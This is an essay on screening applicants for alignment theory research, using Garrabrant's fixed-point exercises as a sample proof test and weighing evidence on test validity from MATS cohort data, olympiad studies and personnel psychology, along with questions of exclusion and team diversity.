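In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, published three sets of exercises on fixed points. He wrote them to train people for research in agent foundations, not to select candidates. Readers have posted solutions online, so the exercises would be a poor choice for an employer's test. But two of the early ones together make a good sample problem, because the early exercises need very little background and lead up to Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which MIRI had used in its work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

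A fixed point of a function *f* is an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. The problem has two parts:

- A row of dots is joined by *n* edges, each linking a dot to the next one. Every dot is blue or green, the leftmost is blue and the rightmost is green. Prove that an odd number of edges have ends of different colours. (This is the one-dimensional case of Sperner's lemma.)
- Use this to prove that every continuous function from the interval [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. You may assume the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which implies that any sequence of points in [0,1] has a subsequence that converges to a point in [0,1].

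To prove the lemma, we move along the row from left to right. The colour changes exactly when we cross an edge whose ends differ. We start on blue, so we are on blue after an even number of changes and on green after an odd number. We finish on green, so the number of changes is odd.

If *f*(0) = 0 or *f*(1) = 1, that endpoint is a fixed point. Otherwise *f*(0) > 0 and *f*(1) < 1, because *f* maps [0,1] into itself. We divide [0,1] into *n* equal parts and put a dot at each division, including the ends. We colour a dot at *x* blue if *f*(*x*) > *x*, and green if *f*(*x*) ≤ *x*. The dot at 0 is blue and the dot at 1 is green, so by the lemma at least one edge has a blue end and a green end. We call these ends *bₙ* and *gₙ*, which are 1/*n* apart.

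Doing this for every *n* gives a sequence of blue ends *bₙ* and a sequence of green ends *gₙ*. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, some subsequence of the blue ends converges to a point *p* in [0,1]. The matching green ends also converge to *p*, since the distance between the two shrinks to zero. Because *f* is continuous, *f*(*bₙ*) > *bₙ* for every *n* implies *f*(*p*) ≥ *p*, and *f*(*gₙ*) ≤ *gₙ* for every *n* implies *f*(*p*) ≤ *p*. Therefore *f*(*p*) = *p*.

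The function *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*² illustrates the method. With five parts, the dots at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are blue and those at 0.8 and 1 are green, so the fixed point should be near the edge from 0.6 to 0.8. With ten parts, the edge runs from 0.6 to 0.7. The true fixed point is about 0.618.

### Marking three answers

A marker could borrow the four-grade scale from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), in which about 30 expert mathematicians refereed 39 solutions by AI systems to research problems. Two or three referees read each solution, and the scripts were given animal names to hide which system had written them. The grades were essentially flawless; minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct; major revisions, for a flaw that needs significant work; and rejection, for a strategy that was not clearly salvageable. The top two counted as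 passes. Correctness carried the most weight, though the referees also assessed novelty and the quality of the writing. Some referees still had to ask where the boundaries between grades lay.

Garrabrant provided no marking scheme, so any grades for his exercises are illustrative. The proof above would be graded as essentially flawless. It shows that the applicant can complete an argument, remember the edge cases at 0 and 1, and use continuity where it is needed, but not whether they found the proof themselves or recalled it, how long they took, or whether they would have thought to ask the question.

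Suppose another applicant proves the lemma and colours the dots in the same way, but then writes, "As *n* grows, these edges shrink to a point *p*, and by continuity *f*(*p*) = *p*." The edges do get shorter, but they need not converge to a single point. If the graph of *f* crosses the diagonal at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the chosen edge could be near 0.2 whenever *n* is even and near 0.8 whenever *n* is odd. Passing to a convergent subsequence fixes this in one line, and the applicant was allowed to assume the theorem that guarantees one exists, so minor revisions would be a fair grade.

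A marker can't tell from the script whether this applicant missed the problem, thought it too obvious to mention, or ran out of time. The marker can find out in five minutes by drawing the graph with three crossings and asking the applicant which point the edges shrink to. Some people point out such a gap themselves. One reader who posted solutions to Garrabrant's exercises wrote, at a harder one, that continuity ought to settle the last step but that they needed to do more work to show why. An employer should prefer this to a script that covers the same gap with a confident "clearly". Abouzaid and colleagues' referees repeatedly found that the AI systems handled routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult ones, so it is worth reading the hardest step of any script first, which here is the step from many short edges to a single point.

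A third applicant draws a picture. The graph of *f* starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere, and the crossing is a fixed point. This is a good idea and arguably the core of the proof, but the applicant still has to prove that the graph must cross. The argument fails if we allow only the rational numbers between 0 and 1. The function 1 − *x*² takes rational numbers to rational numbers, is still continuous, and has a graph that looks the same on paper. Yet it has no fixed point there, because the graph would have to meet the diagonal at (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational.

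The picture might get major revisions, since the strategy is right but nearly all the work is missing. It shows that the applicant has a feel for the problem, which is useful early in a project, but not whether they can tell a picture from a proof. Showing them the rational example would help settle this. An applicant with mathematical maturity is likely to see at once that the argument never used any property that distinguishes the real numbers from the rationals, while one without it may insist that the picture is obviously right.

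An applicant can also give a shorter correct proof, in two lines, by applying the intermediate value theorem to *f*(*x*) − *x*. The theorem is a standard result in any first course on analysis. If the question had not told applicants to use the lemma, the two-line proof would deserve full marks, and the marker would have learnt only that the applicant had taken such a course.

### An open follow-up

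None of these answers shows whether the applicant can come up with definitions. MATS warns fellows in its theory track that finding the right formalisation is part of the work, so a test for such posts should include some formalisation. A follow-up to the fixed point problem might read: "A forecaster announces what share of a town will attend a festival. People hear the forecast and may change their plans. Is there always a forecast that comes true? Turn this into mathematics, and state your assumptions and what your result leaves out."

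A competent answer lets *f*(*x*) be the share of people who attend after hearing a forecast that a share *x* will attend. A forecast that comes true is then a fixed point of *f*, and one exists if *f* is continuous. A weak answer cites a fixed-point theorem without saying what *f* is or why it should be continuous.

A better answer tries to break the assumption. Suppose everybody hates crowds, so they all come if the forecast attendance is 60% or less and stay at home if it is higher. Then *f* jumps from 1 to 0, and every forecast is wrong. The applicant might add that people in a large town have different tolerances for crowds, which would smooth out the jump, or that *f* may not exist if attendance also depends on the weather.

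In the best answers, applicants would question the goal of forecasting accurately. If people come only when they expect others to, *f* might be *x*², and a forecast that nobody will attend would come true, as would a forecast that everybody will. The theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists but does not determine which one to announce. Training an AI system only to forecast accurately would not favor the full festival over the empty one, although the townspeople would prefer it. An applicant who points this out has noticed that a precise version of the question left out something that mattered, as the first definitions of the off button did.

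Marking this is harder than marking a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues restricted their own project to proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce useful definitions or interesting conjectures, and it isn't clear that employers can measure this any better in people. It helps if two markers work separately, each writing down what the applicant defined and assumed, and which assumption the applicant managed to break. They can then compare notes before giving a grade. If they disagree because the applicant defined something neither expected, they should probably talk to the applicant.

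## Do these tests predict good research?

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows alignment theorists from a proof-based work test to their later research. The groups that hire them are probably too small to run one alone. ARC's first public hiring round, for example, aimed to add one or two people. Psychologists usually measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its scores and later performance, where 0 means the scores are no guide and 1 means a perfect match. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

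The evidence on whether these tests work is therefore indirect. MATS has compared a coding test with mentors' ratings of its fellows, economists have tracked the careers of olympiad contestants, and psychologists have studied work samples and interviews in hiring for ordinary jobs.

### A coding test at MATS

The MATS data come closest to answering this question, because the fellows do alignment research and experienced researchers rate them. MATS released 31 analyses of its own selection process in May 2026 (MATS, 2026). Applicants to cohorts 7, 8 and 9 took the same CodeSignal coding test. Mentors later scored each fellow on skill in the field, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, and MATS averaged the four scores. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the coding scores with admission and with these ratings.

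| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and ratings | Correlation with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Good coders were clearly more likely to be admitted, but their mentors did not rate them any higher than other participants. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding score and mentor rating was about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

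The first result is weaker evidence for the test than it appears, because reviewers could see the scores. If an employer relies on a test, the scores will predict whom the employer chooses, even if the test is bad. In another example, from the 2026 cohort, MATS gave its empirical applicants a composite score and let only the higher scorers reach the final stage, where mentors ranked the people they wanted. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the composite predicted whom mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants but only 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. Much of the higher figure came from the cutoff itself, because mentors could not rank anyone the composite had eliminated.

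The second result depends on how good the ratings are, because a test can't correlate highly with ratings that are mostly noise. There are reasons to doubt these ratings. Mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. In MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, a single factor of "overall quality" accounts for 60–70% of the variation in the four scores. Reviewers also graded a research plan that each fellow wrote during the programme. MATS found that these grades correlated only weakly with the mentors' ratings, and that the correlation decreased across the cohorts. Either the two groups were judging different things or at least one of them was judging badly.

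The ratings were not all noise, though. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a regression used the coding score, education, the skills listed on the CV and, for cohorts 8 and 9, human reviewers' scores for things such as research independence and publication record. Together these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in the ratings. (MATS's written summary puts the ceiling at about 25%, which its own table contradicts.)

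These percentages overstate the features' predictive value, because a regression on a small sample always fits some noise. MATS seems to have used five features for cohort 7 and nine for cohorts 8 and 9. Nine useless features would explain about 14% of the variance among the 67 fellows in cohort 8, and 17% among the 55 in cohort 9. Five would explain about 9% in cohort 7, where the actual features explained 8%. So the application contained useful information in cohort 8 and may have in cohort 9, but there was no sign of it in cohort 7.

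Human judgement seems to have supplied most of that information. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the human reviewers' scores alone explained 16% of the variance in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. Automated counts of the applicant's skills, sorted into three levels of expertise, explained 5% and 6%, barely more than chance would. MATS points out that this comparison is not a fair test of its newer automated system, which does more than count skills.

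Employers in alignment theory have reason to be cautious about these results. Writing a program to a specification is different from finding a proof, and the MATS analyses of the 2026 cohort mostly cover empirical streams, not the theory track. The analysis has no named author and makes no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so a single striking figure may be due to chance. The near-zero correlation with ratings is more reliable than most of the other results because it appeared in three cohorts.

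### What selection does to a correlation

A standard objection to results like this one is that the ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted, so they cannot show how badly the rejected applicants would have done. Measuring only people who were already selected can weaken a correlation, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with research performance among all applicants, and both follow bell curves. The scores then account for 25% of the variance in performance, and everything else (persistence, luck, a good supervisor) accounts for 75%. If an employer hires the top 10% by score, the people hired have similar scores, with only about 17% of the variance found among all applicants. If the total variance in performance was 100 units, the part the scores account for shrinks from 25 units to about 4, while the rest stays at 75. Among the people hired,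 the scores therefore account for about 4 units out of 79, or about 5%, which is a correlation of 0.23.

The test is as good as before, but an employer who looked only at its staff would see a correlation of 0.23 and might well drop the test.

This happens in practice too, though usually less dramatically. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues cite a 1984 review of cognitive ability tests. The average correlation with job performance was 0.30 when employers tested applicants but did not use the scores to choose among them, and 0.26 when they did.

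This kind of range restriction cannot by itself explain the MATS result. If MATS had admitted people strictly by coding score, every admitted applicant would have outscored every rejected one, and the AUC would have been 1. With an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 and about one applicant in ten admitted, the spread of coding scores should have shrunk by only 6% to 12%, again assuming bell curves. If nothing else had affected the correlation, a true value of 0.5 would still have shown up as about 0.45.

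Applicants with poor coding scores probably needed another strength to get in. As an invented example, suppose that MATS admits 50 strong coders and 20 weak coders with outstanding research records, and that mentors give both groups an average of 7 out of 10. The correlation between coding and ratings is then about zero. Hundreds of weak coders with ordinary records might have averaged 4, but they weren't admitted, so mentors never rated them.

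Suppose that everything the selectors considered, taken together, had a correlation of 0.6 with later performance, which would be very good. Given the AUCs in the table, selection could then make a true correlation of somewhere between 0.18 and 0.26 appear to be zero. It could not hide a correlation of 0.5, even if the selectors had predicted performance perfectly. Noisy ratings and small samples leave some room for error, but the coding test probably predicted mentors' ratings only modestly at best.

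There are traces of this trade-off in the data. MATS also reports the correlation of the coding score with each of the four ratings. In cohort 8 it was −0.12 for skill in the field, but −0.33 for both knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The correlation with commitment was negative in all three cohorts, as one would expect if reviewers forgave weak coding in people who already cared about the problem. However, MATS calls these correlations small and inconsistent, and mentors' four scores tend to be correlated with each other, so the differences are weak evidence.

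In 2026, MATS let 14 people through to the final stage because of their coding scores, although their composite scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the usual way. So mentors wanted some people whom the main rule would have eliminated, though nobody yet knows how well they did.

An employer can avoid most of this trouble by giving the test but not looking at the scores until later. ARC, for instance, could give its puzzles to visiting researchers on their first day, keep the answers sealed for ten weeks, and then compare them with what the visitors had achieved. With a handful of visitors at a time, collecting enough data would take years unless several groups used the same puzzles and pooled their results.

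### Mathematics in the MATS data

The coding test doesn't directly measure mathematics, but MATS also had an AI model grade the mathematical background in each application to its 2026 cohort. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* relates this grade to whether mentors ranked the applicant. The relationship was strongest in the eight streams on empirical interpretability, where researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. The coefficient there was +1.16, meaning that an applicant one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked, with the other grades held equal. Research skills had the next largest coefficient, at +0.81.

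Other mentors cared far less. The coefficient was +0.15, close to no effect, for streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems, and −0.11 for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. The +0.15 comes from MATS's table, although its commentary describes the figure as strongly negative. Interpretability mentors ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants, so even their large coefficient is uncertain.

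These are mentors' preferences, and the mentors may be right about what their projects need. Nobody has yet checked whether the interpretability fellows who are strongest in mathematics do the best work.

An outside test provides some evidence about engineering skill. In 2026, 87 applicants to a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI completed its five-hour research engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of −0.17 between the mathematics grade and the score on this task (95% interval −0.37 to 0.05). The correlation was 0.05 for the composite score and only 0.15 even for the coding test. These applicants had all passed several rounds of selection, so the trade-off described above may have lowered the correlations. There is also little reason to expect mathematical background to predict engineering skill. Still, the result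 suggests that employers who want both mathematical and engineering skill should test for each.

The research-taste test that some streams used in 2026 resembles conceptual work more closely, because it asks applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS found that mentors ranked 26 of the 55 people in the test's top band and six of the 50 in its bottom band. Scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the composite, so the test measured something the rest of the application did not. It will not be clear whether that is taste, or whether it leads to better research, until mentors have rated these fellows.

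MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* also found that application features separated fellows who later published from those who did not, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. However, MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people, and one of the four groups had only 21 fellows. With that many features and that few people, useless features could do nearly as well. In cohorts 8 and 9, the reviewers' score for the applicant's existing publication record contributed most to the prediction. This mildly supports employers like ALTER that ask for a research record, though people who have published before may simply be more inclined to publish again.

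### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

There is much better evidence on whether people who do well at set problems also do well in mathematical research. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked all 4,710 people who competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000, using databases of doctorates and of mathematical publications up to 2015. It compared contestants from the same country and the same year's contest.

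Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A ten-point difference, a little less than one standard deviation among contestants, was associated with roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. These associations are remarkable because the contestants were all among the best young problem-solvers in their countries, and such a narrow range of ability should greatly weaken any correlation.

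Points on the harder IMO problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. This is little evidence against ARC's fairly easy puzzles, because ability varies far more among job applicants than among IMO contestants.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that an IMO gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. Only about nine of the IMO contestants they studied (0.2%) won a Fields Medal, so the multiple could easily have been quite different.

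Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the comparison to 126 scientific prizes awarded between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won one, compared with one in 862 undergraduate alumni of Caltech, which had the best record of the universities they examined. Yet IMO contestants won only 12.6% of the mathematics prizes. Some of the other winners must have left school before their countries took part or before the contest was popular. Even so, the lack of a medal is very weak evidence against a candidate, although having one is strong evidence in their favour. Agarwal and Gaule say that a mathematician need not have been good at olympiad problems as a teenager.

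In 2012, MIRI asked for people at the level of an IMO medallist. This evidence supports the belief that such people are unusually likely to create new mathematics. It doesn't show that they are unusually likely to find the right question about AI, since the studies count theorems, citations and prizes in established fields. Agarwal and Gaule note that research includes conceptualisation and generating hypotheses, which the contest does not test and which they did not measure separately. In the 2020 study, a contestant who left mathematics and did excellent conceptual work on alignment would count as having produced nothing.

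The link might not carry over to an employer's test for other reasons too. In their *Online Appendix*, Agarwal and Gaule ask whether a high score may itself help, by raising a teenager's confidence or opening the way to a better university. If it does, some of the link comes from the contest's prestige, which a three-hour test taken at home lacks. Contestants from low-income countries also later produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics. Differences in opportunity may likewise lead two people with equal scores on a proof test to very different careers.

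### Work samples and interviews in other jobs

Psychologists have compared selection methods across thousands of ordinary jobs, and work samples long ranked near the top. A well-known 1998 summary put their validity at 0.54. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that this figure and many others were too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restate the 2022 estimates and explain why they think the earlier ones were too high in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

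The mistake was in the correction for range restriction. Reviewers had measured how severe the restriction was in studies where employers used the test to choose applicants, then applied the same correction to all studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested current employees, whom their employers had usually chosen in some other way. Those employees' scores were not very restricted, so the correction was too large for most of the studies.

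| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. Structured interviews have the highest average validity in the table, but the range is 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, so a badly designed one may predict performance less well than a typical work sample. An unstructured interview, which is just a conversation, may have no predictive value. A newer review of studies from this century found a validity of only 0.23 for cognitive ability.

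A proof-based work test could fit more than one row, depending on the job and the questions. If the job is to prove bounds, a test that asks for a proof is a work sample. A test on standard theorems in probability is closer to a job knowledge test. Three hours of puzzles that need no special knowledge closely resemble a test of cognitive ability, and an employer who calls them a work sample may be claiming too much.

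Puzzles may still suit beginners. Sackett and colleagues write that work samples and knowledge tests make little sense when people will learn the job after they arrive. They also write that cognitive ability has long been the best predictor of how well people learn in training, although nobody has yet rechecked that result with the new corrections. ARC takes people who have never studied the theory of neural networks, so how fast they learn matters a great deal in a ten-week visit.

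Sackett and colleagues also distinguish what people can do at full effort, while someone is watching, from what they do over months. A timed test measures performance at full effort, but research depends heavily on sustained work, because a theorist may have to keep returning to a definition that has already failed several times. A longer task or a trial period should reveal more about how a candidate works over time.

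Some psychologists reject the lower estimates. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that range restriction among current employees is often substantial, partly because it is not unusual for employers to hire 30% of applicants or fewer. Sackett and colleagues reply that restriction is large only when the employer's original selection method was very similar to the test in question, which they say is uncommon. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, also object to the ranking, partly because it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones, and abilities, such as intelligence, with methods, such as interviews, which can measure almost anything. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*,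 defend their choices against both complaints.

The dispute matters less to a theory group than it might seem. Even the older figure of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variance in performance unexplained. Almost all of these studies also rely on supervisors' ratings of performance in ordinary jobs, so the correlation for alignment theorists could be outside the disputed range.

### Two hundred applicants

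An employer cannot tell from a correlation how many good people a test will miss. Suppose 200 people apply to a theory group and 10 of them can do the work well. The test passes 70% of the able applicants and 10% of the rest. Seven able people and 19 others pass, so the group has 26 people to interview, of whom 27% are able, compared with 5% of the original applicants. The group has also rejected three able people, the false negatives, and will probably never find out that they were able.

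This trade-off may suit a small group. The group avoids 174 interviews, and only about one in 58 of the applicants it rejected was able. If it has two places to fill, the seven able applicants who passed are more than enough, provided that the interviews can pick them out of the 26. The 30% chance of losing an able applicant at the first stage is more worrying if the group hopes to find the one person in the pool with an extraordinary idea.

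But 70% is optimistic. If ability and test scores follow bell curves, and the able applicants are the best 5%, a test needs a validity above 0.7 for the 26 people it passes to include seven of the ten able ones. None of the methods in the table comes close. With a validity of 0.33, the current estimate for work samples, the 26 would include only about three of the able applicants. With the older estimate of 0.54, they would include about five. A random 26 would include one or two, so the test is still useful, but much less so than the first version of the example suggests.

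For a job that consists of proofs, a good proof test may predict performance better than the average work sample does, but it would have to be much better to reach a validity of 0.7. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six methods combined have a validity of 0.61, and at that level five or six of the ten able applicants would get through.

The group can also lower the pass mark. With a validity of 0.33, letting 60 people through instead of 26 would keep five or six of the able applicants instead of three. The extra 34 interviews would take 68 hours of a researcher's time at two hours each, the length of ARC's interviews in 2022. A shorter second stage, such as the half-hour conversation about a flawed proof or a vague definition that a marker might want anyway, would reduce that to 17 hours.

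## Whom the screen leaves out and whether teams become alike

A lower pass mark lets through some able people who took the test and did only moderately well. It does not help people who never applied or whose strengths the test does not measure. Critics of mathematical screens complain that such people could have done good work but never get the chance. They also complain that team members who all got in by the same standard may share methods and blind spots, a situation known as hiring monoculture.

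An employer can turn away able applicants without hiring a team of similar people, and vice versa. With two places and a hundred able applicants, it has to turn away 98 of them, but the two it hires may still be very different people. Another employer might judge every applicant fairly and still hire six people who all favor the same methods, because nobody else applied.

### Who could do the work but might not pass

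When MIRI asked in 2012 for people at the level of an IMO medallist, one commenter objected that such success usually takes a fairly well-off family and a relative or teacher who spots the talent early. The commenter had known two medallists at university, both of whom had attended mathematics tutoring programmes as children and had a parent who was a mathematics professor. Another doubted that tutoring mattered so much, since many top scorers train alone or in local groups. A third, who had won a medal at a different science olympiad, had entered only because of a teacher and a school policy, and had nearly missed the first deadline.

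These are anecdotes, mostly about people who succeeded. Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO contestants from low-income countries earned fewer mathematics doctorates than contestants from richer countries with the same scores. This is better evidence that opportunity matters, though mainly after the contest. An employer who asks for a research record instead of setting puzzles may therefore exclude more people for lack of opportunity.

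The first commenter also thought that a little practice on the right kinds of problem could outweigh a lot of talent. An employer can reduce this advantage by publishing old problems with solutions, so that applicants without a coach can practise too.

A time limit works against slow thinkers, whatever their background. Someone who needs 70 minutes per problem will finish two in three hours, and someone who needs 40 minutes will finish four, though both would finish all of them in a day. A participant in the 2012 discussion quoted a Fields medallist who compared contests to spelling bees, in that good spelling is somewhat connected to good writing but some fine writers can't spell. ARC is willing to consider a research record, which helps a slow applicant who has one, but a slow beginner has little to show besides the test. Timaeus (2026) invites applicants to request adjustments to its process,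 including extra preparation time.

People who have no theorems to show get different answers depending on whom they ask. The master's student who asked about ALTER's post in 2022 was offered a conversation about funding for further study. This was considerate, but the student still had to find a supervisor. Kosoy's planned mentorship programme would not have helped, since it had the same requirement, but the six-week course in learning theory might have. In 2026 an applicant asked Iliad whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses were enough for its programmes, and Iliad said yes.

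It is harder to tell whether a mathematics test would exclude strong conceptual thinkers. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI company Conjecture, listed several false beliefs about what conceptual research requires. One was that you need to master mathematics and philosophy, when a lot of good conceptual work uses only the basics of both. This is an argument against hard tests more than against easy ones. Nearly all the successful conceptual work in alignment theory has come from people with mathematical maturity, so a fairly easy proof test with a generous time limit would probably exclude few of them, while an olympiad-level test could exclude most.

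Many able people also rule themselves out. A participant in 2012 suspected that a large share of those who do well in the Putnam competition put it down to luck, and so would not respond to an invitation for people who had done well. The proposed remedy was to name a score above which everyone should get in touch, even if they thought they had just been lucky.

MATS knowingly accepted this kind of loss. For its winter 2023–24 programme it admitted 15% of 429 applicants, and most mentors set demanding questions or tasks. In MATS's account of the programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that the process may discourage some promising people from applying. They would rather reject a strong participant than admit a weak one, because mentors' time is scarce and they expect most of the programme's impact to come from a few exceptional people. The point about mentors' time is convincing.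 The other reason also supports the opposite policy, because if a few people produce most of the value, rejecting one of them loses a lot of it.

A trial period would suit a slow thinker better than a three-hour test, but it excludes people who can't leave a job or a family for ten weeks. Pay also affects who applies. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more people, but it heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher.

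### The backgrounds of ARC's and Timaeus's researchers

The published biographies of ARC's researchers suggest varied backgrounds, at least within mathematics. MATS describes five of them. Besides the set theorist, the complexity theorist and the statistical physicist, they are Christiano, whose doctorate was in statistical learning theory, and Wilson Wu, who had worked on singular learning theory and on compact proofs (short proofs about how well a network performs). Timaeus, which has about 20 people, lists algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, information theory, statistical physics, optimisation theory and learning theory among their backgrounds.

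This variety could be useful. Given the toy problem about a network's average output, a set theorist might look for a strange network that breaks the rule, while a statistical physicist might ask what happens as the layers become very wide. Still, everyone on both lists comes from a mathematical subject, with no philosophers, economists or psychologists.

The lists don't show whether the teams think alike. The ARC biographies cover people who supervise fellows, and Timaeus's description of the theorist's job gives only examples. Training also may not predict a person's views, since two set theorists may disagree about everything that matters in alignment, and a physicist and a complexity theorist may have learned the subject from the same few essays. The lists also leave out the people who applied and failed, so they don't show what effect the hiring tests had.

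In theory, hiring by test score makes team members alike only in that score and in traits related to it. A proof test would select people with similar ability to do proofs and similar related traits, such as years of mathematical training, but it would not by itself make them agree about which problems matter. An interviewer who looks for people with the "right" research taste could easily produce that agreement.

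A team could look for shared blind spots by asking two members to criticise the same plan separately. Suppose each finds ten flaws, and three of them appear on both lists. The standard formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two samples gives 10 × 10 ÷ 3, or about 33 flaws in total. The two critics have found 17, so about half remain. If nine flaws appear on both lists, the estimate is about 11, and the critics have found them all.

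That result is reassuring only if the two critics search independently, as the formula assumes. Two people with the same blind spots would also find the same nine flaws, however many others there were. The team can't tell these cases apart without asking someone who thinks differently.

Alignment researchers may not often test each other's claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, one person coded it, and it covered mainly experimental areas. Theory has some protection because any competent reader can check a proof, but a reader with the same training as the author may accept the same bad definition.

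### Six researchers with a 10% chance each

An invented example illustrates the argument for variety. Suppose a team has six researchers, each with a 10% chance of solving a problem, and only one of them needs to succeed. If their chances are independent, all six fail with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the team has a 47% chance of success. If they think so similarly that they all succeed or all fail together, the team's chance is 10%, and five of the six add nothing. Six independent researchers with a 1.7% chance each would also give the team a 10% chance.

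Real teams fall somewhere in between. Suppose the six share one approach, which may or may not be workable. If it is, each researcher succeeds or fails independently, and if it isn't, they all fail. In every row of the table below, each researcher's overall chance of success is still 10%.

| Chance that the approach is workable | Each researcher's chance if it is | Team's chance of success | Chance each that six independent researchers would need to match it |
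| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 47% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1.7% |

Variety is worth a small sacrifice in individual ability if the approach has an even chance of being workable, and a large one if the approach will probably fail. Alignment theory looks closer to the lower rows, since its agendas rest on assumptions that nobody has been able to test. Conjecture made a similar case for variety in 2022, arguing that no existing approach seemed likely to give a full solution.

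The calculation changes when a project needs everyone to succeed. Suppose six people each prove one part of a theorem, and each has a 90% chance of success. If their chances are independent, they finish the theorem only 53% of the time, compared with 90% if they all succeed or fail together. Variety is therefore most useful while people are trying different ideas, and less useful once they have chosen one and divided up the proof. The argument for variety also assumes that somebody will recognise the successful idea, which is difficult in alignment theory.

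Some experimental evidence suggests that variety helps, but it comes from much easier tasks. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) analysed 500 online conversations in which small groups discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the group must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

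By several measures of cognitive diversity, more diverse groups did better. One of those measures was group size, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer, even if its members think in much the same way. If each person has a 10% chance of knowing it, the chance that at least one does is 19% for a pair and 41% for a group of five. The number of different ideas a group started with is a better measure, but results from a short puzzle with a known answer are weak evidence about research that takes years.

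*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes how a lack of variety could do harm over a longer period, because an early success can commit a group of similar people to one approach even when another would have been better. It also says that diversity in human teams makes coordination harder and leads to misunderstandings and personal tension.

### The need for a shared language

A small theory group has good reason to worry about those problems. If each pair in a group of six needs an extra hour a week to understand each other, each person loses five hours a week. A group of three that hires a sociologist may also have nobody who can judge the sociologist's work.

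*Sails and Anchors* (2023), a study of scientific teams, suggests that high cognitive diversity may hinder communication, particularly when members rarely work outside their own areas. Diversity seemed to help teams whose members were more exploratory, and the study found no level of diversity at which it stopped helping them. If this is right, a small group should favour people who have already changed fields, as several of ARC's researchers have.

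Mathematical maturity can give a team a shared language. A set theorist and a physicist can settle many disagreements by writing down a definition and looking for a counterexample. This is a good reason to require some mathematics from everyone on a small team, but not to rank applicants who meet that requirement by their mathematics alone.

### Refine and PIBBSS

Shimi set up a programme called Refine at Conjecture in 2022 to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas. He thought existing training programmes relied too much on established researchers, who passed on their own way of seeing the problem along with their knowledge. Refine therefore used a generalist mentor, initially Shimi himself. Its selection criteria were, in order of priority, resourcefulness, unusual ideas and an understanding of alignment, and they did not include mathematics.

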